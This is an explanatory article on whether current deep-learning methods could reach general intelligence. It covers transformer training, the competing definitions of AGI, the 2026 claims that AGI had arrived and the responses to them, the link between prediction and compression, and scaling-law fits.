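# Whether current deep learning methods can reach general intelligence

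## The question and the methods it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across practically all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ in the details. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, includes the highest levels of human creativity, as Kahn reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (2026). ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes reasoning tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

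Most work towards AGI now focuses on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and especially on large language models, which are very large networks that learn to predict text. OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are all large language models. Experts disagree about whether these methods can reach general intelligence. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, forecast "Nobel-level" research by AI models in several fields within two years. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said there that language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. Kahn reported both remarks. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what "current methods" include, because a system sold in 2026 is much more than a network that predicts text.

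### How a current system is made

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a vector. Developers can also convert images and sound into tokens.

The vectors pass through a transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It consists of a stack of layers. Each layer first performs an operation called attention, in which the network computes how relevant every earlier position in the text is to each position and mixes in information accordingly. A smaller network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers that govern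 these steps are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer.

A small invented example shows what happens in pretraining, the first training stage. Take the words "The kettle is on the" and a toy vocabulary of three possible next tokens. The untuned model gives "stove" a score of 3, "table" a score of 2 and "roof" a score of 1. To get probabilities, the software raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to each score and divides by the total:

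- stove: 20.1 / 30.2 = 67%
- table: 7.4 / 30.2 = 24%
- roof: 2.7 / 30.2 = 9%

Suppose the training text continues with "table". The error, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. Here the loss is about 1.41. The training algorithm then calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. If the new scores are 2.7, 2.4 and 1, the probability of "table" rises to 39% and the loss falls to 0.95. Real steps are far smaller, and each one averages over many passages. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens, most of them written by people. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the network again.

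After pretraining, a model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change that in post-training, which covers all later training. At first they mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, with people rewarding the answers they liked. Increasingly, they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts tasks that can be checked automatically, such as writing programs or mathematical proofs, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what models know still comes from pretraining.

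Reinforcement learning has also made models better at using a chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. This text lets the model do more computation on a question. A standard transformer performs a fixed sequence of operations for each token, however hard the question is. LeCun raised a similar objection in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, where he described language models as input-output systems with a fixed amount of computation. With a chain of thought, each intermediate token becomes input for the next, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of working runs its network a thousand times before it answers.

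A model's weights normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. The model can still adapt to material in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning, but the adaptation lasts only as long as the material stays in the context. Amodei gave an early example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei*. Shown a list of house prices and floor areas, a model would continue the pattern and so carry out a rough linear regression on data it had not been trained on. Some developers do update a model's weights after release. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast from Sequoia Capital, Javed pointed to the code editor Cursor, whose makers update its autocomplete model with batches of data from many users.

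The last layer is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated calls. A model by itself only emits tokens. If those tokens contain a request to run a program, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Benchmark makers call this software a harness, and it can greatly change a result. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same reasoning setting, it scored 98.6% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations, and the run cost less. Both scores therefore measure the model and its harness together.

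### Five claims that the debate runs together

"Current methods can reach AGI" may mean any of the first three claims below, and "something is missing" may mean either of the last two.

1. Larger pretraining is enough: more parameters, data and computation, with no other change.
2. Pretraining plus post-training is enough.
3. Pretraining plus post-training is enough once a scaffold supplies tools, memory and repeated calls.
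4. Neural networks are enough, but they need new training objectives or new architectures.
5. Neural networks are not enough, and the system also needs non-neural components such as explicit symbols, logical rules or a search over programs.

An argument against larger pretraining does not refute the other four claims, though people often think it does. LeCun's best-known statement on the subject, from a May 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, is that human-level AI will not come "by just scaling up LLMs". Read strictly, that rejects only the first claim, and Amodei could agree with it. The line between scaffolds and non-neural components is also unclear. A code interpreter is symbolic and non-neural, so anyone who allows scaffolds already allows some symbolic components. The fifth claim adds something only if it requires symbolic machinery within the reasoning process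 itself, beyond a tool that the network may or may not call.

None of the six people whose views follow argues that larger pretraining alone will produce general intelligence. Amodei is the most optimistic. He told Patel that what models gain from pretraining and reinforcement learning, together with in-context learning, "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, which is the second claim, but he said he did not know for sure. When he described such a system at work, he gave it control of a computer screen and access to past projects, so in practice he assumes a scaffold.

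Hassabis's position falls between the view that current methods are nearly enough and the view that neural networks need something new. At Davos he said that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs", and according to Kahn he listed the gaps as learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. In a later podcast quoted by Transformer, he said existing techniques might scale to AGI "with some innovation" and gave a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

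LeCun and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, both hold that neural networks need new methods, but they propose different ones. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict the next state of the world after an imagined action, and then plan with those predictions, as he explained in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Sutton objects that a model's weights stop changing after release. He told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps a quarter of intelligence, and he proposes learning algorithms that keep changing the weights from a single stream of experience without destroying what the network has already learned. Javed, his co-founder, added that using these algorithms would mean training a new model from the start, not simply applying them to an existing one.

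François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus want AI systems to include non-neural components. The first goal of Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is to merge deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that fits given examples. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be joined to explicit symbols. He also rejects the claim that AGI is already here. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, when Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

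Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that "Deep learning is not enough to beat ARC Prize". In November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first ARC test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third. Whether the prediction failed depends on what "deep learning" means, which is why the claims need separating. If it covers everything in a commercial system, the prediction failed. If it meant a pretrained network that answers in one pass, the scores do not test the prediction, since systems like GPT-6.2 add reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and a harness. The scores are strong evidence against the view that post-training and harnesses would add little.

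### The common form of the sceptical arguments

The arguments against current methods differ in subject but share a skeleton:

- General intelligence needs X.
- Current methods cannot acquire X.
- Therefore current methods cannot reach general intelligence.

LeCun, Sutton and Marcus each argue that general intelligence requires some X, that current methods lack X, and that current methods therefore cannot reach general intelligence. For LeCun, X is a model that predicts the consequences of actions. For Sutton it is learning that never stops, and for Marcus it is the manipulation of symbols. The argument is valid, so a critic has to deny that general intelligence requires X, deny that current methods lack it, or dispute what counts as a current method. Critics have made all three replies to Sutton's argument.

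One can deny that X is needed. Amodei did so for continual learning when he told Patel that "you get most of the way there without it". He cited programming, where a newcomer may need six months to understand a large body of code, whereas a model reads it into its context and starts work. Patel objected that programming is a special case, because the code is a written record of the job and few other jobs leave one. He has tried for years to hand simple editing tasks to language models and still hires people, who improve with feedback over months. His objection is a good one, but it shows only that continual learning is useful in many jobs, while the first premise requires that no other ability could replace it.

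One can accept that general intelligence requires X and reply that X emerges in training. In-context learning, for example, appeared as transformers grew and their training data broadened, without anyone programming it in. Amodei describes it as something like human learning on the job, "a little weaker and a little short term". Sutton replies that the weights never change, so the model has learned nothing in his sense. Models have some of X if it means adapting to new circumstances, but lack it if it means permanently changing their weights. With the second meaning, the premise that intelligence requires X needs a separate defence, because it is not obvious that intelligence requires one particular mechanism. The meaning of X can shift in the same way in many of the debate's arguments, so the test is whether they still hold when X has one meaning throughout.

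The remaining reply is that developers can add X. Amodei sees a good chance that continual learning will arrive within a year or two, perhaps just through longer contexts. Those who give this reply accept the second premise for today's systems but deny that it matters much. How well the reply defends current methods depends on how much developers have to add. A longer context or a better memory file changes the scaffold, but an algorithm that requires developers to train a new model from scratch, as Javed thinks his does, is a new method. If such an algorithm proved necessary, the sceptics would have been right about current methods.

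The word "cannot" in the second premise also covers two different claims. The first is that a method is incapable of X in principle, either because no setting of the weights could produce X or because this kind of training would never find such a setting, whatever the data and computation. The second is that the method could achieve X but is too inefficient in practice, because it would require more data, money or human labour than anyone will provide before a better method comes along. LeCun's "never" is worded as a claim about principle, while Sutton says explicitly that his objection is practical. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked why one could not start from a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in the history of the field it has always turned out badly, because researchers became locked into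 the approach built on human knowledge.

A single clear success would refute the claim that current methods cannot reach general intelligence, while the claim that they are inefficient has to be judged by costs and trends. These methods do need far more data than people do. Transformer compares the 50 supervised hours that a Florida teenager must log before getting a driving licence with the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven. Waymo's system, which is not a language model, still makes odd mistakes. Amodei accepts that language models also need more data than people and calls this a genuine puzzle, but he guesses that it does not matter because skills stay available once trained.

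Anyone who argues that current methods are inefficient has to say which resource is scarce. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra with the more generous harness finished 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. It needed little experience within the test, but its training had used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That much training may be acceptable for a company that trains a model once and then runs many copies of it, but it is much harder to accept for a robot that has to learn its way around one particular house.

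## Definitions of general intelligence and claims that it has arrived

Five definitions of general intelligence recur in the debate. They differ enough that two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, a vast amount of training counts against a system under only some of them.

### Five definitions

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract of the five. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by experts and condensed them into one idea: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote the idea as a formula:

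Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent here is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could calculate, including random ones, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
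- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the sequence itself will reproduce it.

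The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe an environment, so one that takes 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter chose this weight to reward agents that follow Occam's razor by preferring simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The measure also penalises specialists such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which would score very low because it can only play chess.

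Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats it as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that the score depends on which reference computer runs the programs, and that environments more complex than 100 bits, which are almost all of them, hardly affect it. The formula also sets no threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues including Legg and Hutter, places human-level AGI on a continuum that ends in a theoretical optimum called universal AI.

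Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns experience into new skills, given what it knew beforehand. If two people play chess equally well, but one learned in fifty games and the other in five thousand, Chollet would credit the first with more intelligence. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), summarizes his view as the claim that making a model bigger and giving it more data does not in itself make it more intelligent.

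OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If she is right, a system could become AGI without changing, because the labour market had changed. OpenAI also describes AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

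Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, replaces the single threshold with a grid that rates systems by generality and performance. To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", according to the version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the performance thresholds: a Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th, while a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a narrow Virtuoso. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, Emerging. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes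 a taxonomy of human cognition because existing tests cover too little of it and rarely include sound comparisons with people.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores an AI on ten abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

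| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), one advantage of this scheme is that psychologists fixed the ten areas in advance, so a developer cannot pass by excelling in only a few favourable ones. Giving the areas equal weight is harder to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn nine points for speed and none for storing memories, and questions whether a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

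### One system, five verdicts

A hypothetical system proves theorems better than nearly all mathematicians and does other desk work about as well as an educated adult. It can learn new material during a session but retains none of it afterward.

Hendrycks and colleagues would give the system at most 90 points, so they would not count it as AGI. Its exceptional mathematical ability earns only the ten points that GPT-5 already had. On the DeepMind grid it is at least a Virtuoso in mathematics, but its general rating depends on what "learning new skills" means. An assessor could rate it Competent if learning within a session counts, but would leave it at Emerging if a skill has to last beyond the session.

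On Chollet's measure, the system would score well on anything it can learn in an afternoon from few examples. It would score badly on skills that take people months to learn, because it starts each day without what it learned the day before. Its mathematical ability would count for little if it came from an enormous amount of training.

Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, whether general intelligence has arrived depends on how much paid work can be done in separate sessions, and on whether a scaffold that saves notes and reloads them the next day counts as part of the system.

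Legg and Hutter's formula gives an agent a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence. Mathematical skill would add little to the score, for the same reason that chess skill adds little to Deep Blue's. Forgetting could lower it substantially, because the formula gives the most weight to simple environments, and some very simple ones reward an agent for remembering a single digit from one session to the next.

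These disagreements are about whether lasting memory is part of intelligence and whether memory outside the network counts, so more facts about the system would not resolve any of them. The same two questions affect the claims people have made about real systems.

### Early claims: 2023

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study of an early version of GPT-4. They tested it on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that one could reasonably see it as an early and incomplete version of AGI. The word "incomplete" was fair, since Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 27 points, with zeros for on-the-spot reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing, although its score for general knowledge was close to GPT-5's.

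That October, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford made a bolder claim in the *Noema* article "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that language models had already achieved the most important part of AGI, generality. Earlier AI programs did one task each, whereas these models handled many topics, tasks and languages, including tasks nobody had specifically trained them for. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1940s machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its flaws. The comparison works if AGI means breadth, but it leaves open how good a system has to be across that breadth, which the DeepMind levels and the psychometric score measure.

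### The argument in *Nature*

The most developed claim came in February 2026 from four academics at the University of California San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Their argument has four premises, which Erika Johnson of the university set out in an article and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes in part:

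1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence is competence of real depth across many domains. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like mechanism or superhuman ability.
3. People infer intelligence in one another from behaviour, and should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models behave with the required breadth and depth.

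Chen and colleagues argue that current language models have general intelligence, and they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. Johnson mentions a 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached it too. The highest tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They do not claim that models have reached it, and they point out that few people do either.

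Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied within weeks. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply, says that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. In a summary reproduced by New Savanna (2026), Capraro says that general intelligence used to mean robustness, generalization and reliability, and that the *Nature* article replaced this with performance on benchmarks. He adds that success on benchmarks does not show that a system can handle novelty, and that two systems can produce the same behaviour by completely different processes.

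In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin also argued that the process behind a system's answers matters. An enormous look-up table with a stored answer for every possible question could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He does not think it is biased to treat the same behaviour as better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a computer. He compares this to shoppers, who recognise fruit at a glance but would be right to look more closely if they knew that someone was making convincing imitations.

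Maudlin is right that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that it is good evidence. A critic who knows how language models are made must still explain their behaviour without appealing to intelligence. Memorisation is the obvious alternative, but it explains success on familiar problems much better than success on new ones. That explanation became less convincing seven months later, when GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Success on those games does not resolve the complaint about reliability, because a system can adapt quickly and still make mistakes that no competent person would.

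Chen and colleagues give weaker arguments for what they leave out of their definition. They answer the objection that language models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but Chollet defines intelligence by the rate of learning, so Chen and colleagues are assuming he is wrong. They also say that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence and that requiring movement is an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, another contributor to the discussion, noticed that their own starting definition was anthropocentric, since it required a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues need another reason to exclude them.

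### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He was more direct in The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), saying "I think we're there", though he left readers to decide for themselves. Huang's declaration followed three days later.

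AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so it assesses Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. The society found no direct results for Astra on several other proposed tests. The reported scores support a claim of great ability in some areas, but showing that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work would require comparisons with workers across many occupations.

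Huang had already declared AGI once that year, using a modest definition. R&D World reports that he counted an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Fortune (2026) reported that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to announce AGI. Huang's own post said that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. The incentive does not make him wrong, but his later claim rests only on his authority because he gave no definition.

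Marcus wrote that Astra still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI despite real progress in areas such as programming, according to Expansión. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of human intelligence. ARC Prize agreed that its test had limits. It called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

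By early December 2026 OpenAI had replaced that version. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its highest setting and tied with its rivals at 62 when run one setting lower. On Epoch's index, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable. He found that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but was surprisingly bad at working out what a user wanted. In *AI #197* he still called Astra the latest frontier model, but he was mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

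In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work and, he says, most actual jobs. He tested Fable against it, and his verdict was "almost". Fable wrote six games for a small keyboard that had no public instructions, but he found important areas in which it fell well behind people.

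### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

In an exchange with Hassabis in December 2025, LeCun argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, so it makes no sense to call human-level AI "general". He supported this with a calculation about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". A brain has roughly 10^14 connections. Even at 32 bits per connection, it could implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those sortings, which is a vanishingly small share.

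Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be best at everything, he said, but a brain can in principle learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, nearly all the sortings in LeCun's calculation would count for almost nothing, because they follow no pattern and so have enormous Kolmogorov complexity. The calculation proves that people are not universal, but not that they are narrow in a world with regularities to learn. LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary. Definitions that compare machines with people, such as the one used by Hendrycks and colleagues, avoid this disagreement.

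LeCun also raised a more practical objection when Elon Musk announced on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived. He answered that there were still no cars that could drive themselves in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk had named no model and given no specific evidence. If a definition of general intelligence includes physical skills, LeCun's example is evidence that AI has not met it. The example is much weaker evidence under Mollick's definition or that of Hendrycks and colleagues, which both leave such skills out.

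### Who moved the bar

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a set of online notes, quotes Chen and colleagues as writing that revising a hypothesis after each AI success amounts to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". Forrester, a consultancy, made a similar charge against Marcus, who co-authored *A Definition of AGI* but pointed to ten harder tasks when Huang made his announcement. Forrester thinks some of those tasks would take superintelligence.

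The charge is only partly fair. Marcus had agreed those tasks with the policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, and they treated success at eight of them as strong evidence of generality. He had also already included reliability in a 2022 definition. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes that definition, which required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". However, Marcus has endorsed two standards and used the stricter one.

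OpenAI's charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work, but the company's leaders have since moved away from that definition. At the Astra briefing, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which no test could confirm or refute. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently dismissed it as an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reported, while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close. Walsh accepted Altman's description but said the term still mattered to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

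For several years the term AGI also had legal force, through a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor. According to Huxiu's commentary, Microsoft would originally have lost its rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI, but the contract did not define AGI. In 2023 the companies added a financial test, which the AI Now Institute describes as the ability to create $100 billion in profits. Because the test measured profits, a less capable system with more customers could pass it when a very capable one did not.

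In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, according to Huxiu, they replaced the trigger with fixed dates, so Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and the revenue share until 2030 regardless of what OpenAI declares. Huxiu draws no conclusion about motives, and the companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons. But under the earlier terms, a formal declaration in September 2026 would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had a strong interest in disputing it. The contract no longer had any terms that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI by the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era.

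## The argument that prediction at scale is enough

Pretraining teaches a network only to predict the next token. The argument that doing this at scale is enough for general intelligence starts from a result in information theory, that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. To do either well, a system has to find the regularities in the text, including some that concern the world the text describes.

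### Why prediction is compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. With the right code, a token that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, one with 1/4 takes two, and one with 1/1,000 takes about ten.

The method, arithmetic coding, divides up the numbers between 0 and 1. For "The kettle is on the", suppose the model now gives simpler probabilities of 1/2 for "stove" and 1/4 each for "table" and "roof". The sender assigns 0 to 0.5 to "stove", 0.5 to 0.75 to "table" and the rest to "roof". If the text continues with "table", any number in that word's range can serve as the message. In binary, all of these numbers begin 0.10, so the sender needs only the digits 10. If the next token is "now", with a probability of 1/2, the sender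 keeps the lower half of the range, 0.5 to 0.625, and the message becomes 100. The two tokens take 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The receiver runs the same model, works out the same ranges and decodes the tokens. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), this method comes within about two bits of the shortest possible code for the whole message, however long the message is.

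The training loss is the same quantity in different units, because it uses the natural logarithm. In the original kettle example, the loss on "table" was 1.41, or 2.0 bits, and a training step cut it to 0.95, or 1.4 bits. Training that lowers the average loss therefore shortens the code.

A model can compress text a good deal by learning spelling and grammar, but it can compress it further with knowledge. For example, encoding the four digits that follow "347 × 28 =" takes about 13 bits for a model that cannot multiply and almost none for one that can.

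### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described what a perfect predictor would do. It would consult every predictor that a computer could run and give more weight to those with shorter programs, much as Legg and Hutter later gave more weight to simpler environments:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x), summed over every computable predictor q

- x is the data so far.
- ℓ(q) is the length in bits of the program for q.
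- q(x) is the probability that q gave to the data.

In an invented example, a 5-bit program treats each digit as a coin toss, and a 10-bit program predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The coin-toss program starts with 32 times the weight of the other because it is 5 bits shorter. If the digits alternate as the longer program predicts, each digit halves the coin-toss program's weight and leaves the longer program's weight unchanged. The weights are equal after five digits, and after fifteen the longer program has 1,024 times the weight of the coin-toss program.

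Delétang and colleagues give the guarantee that follows from the formula: −log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q). If a 10,000-bit program predicts the data well, Solomonoff's predictor will need at most 10,000 more bits than that program to encode all the data, however much arrives and without anyone telling it which program to use. A perfect predictor would thus find any pattern that a computer can express.

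No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to run every program, including some that never finish, and no general procedure can identify those in advance. The theory therefore describes what prediction could achieve in the limit, but it guarantees nothing about a transformer, whose training searches a much smaller set of predictors by making small adjustments to its weights.

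### The argument and its history

The argument for scaling up pretraining goes as follows:

1. A language model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. To reach a low enough loss, a model must represent what produced the text, including the facts and reasoning behind it.
3. The model can use what it has learned on other tasks.
4. Enough data and computation exist to reach that loss.
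5. Therefore larger pretraining can produce general intelligence.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the example of a detective novel to argue that predicting text well requires understanding it. On the last page, the detective announces that he will name the culprit. To predict the next word well, a model has to have followed the plot and the clues.

Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" adds the historical argument that general methods that use growing computation, above all search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly through massive search, after many researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on large numbers of recordings overtook hand-crafted systems. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing itself, surpassed the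 version of AlphaGo that had studied human games.

The history is a good reason to distrust hand-built knowledge, but it does not show that next-token prediction is the method to scale. AlphaGo Zero improved on its predecessors by training without human examples, whereas pretraining depends on them. Sutton himself criticises language models for this dependence.

### How loss falls with scale

In 2022 DeepMind researchers published the best-known formula for how loss falls. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to their final losses:

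L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from a network of limited size and from a limited amount of training.

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the equation. They found that the fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding in the original paper had made the fit look even worse.

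| | E | A | α | B | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| 2024 correction | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

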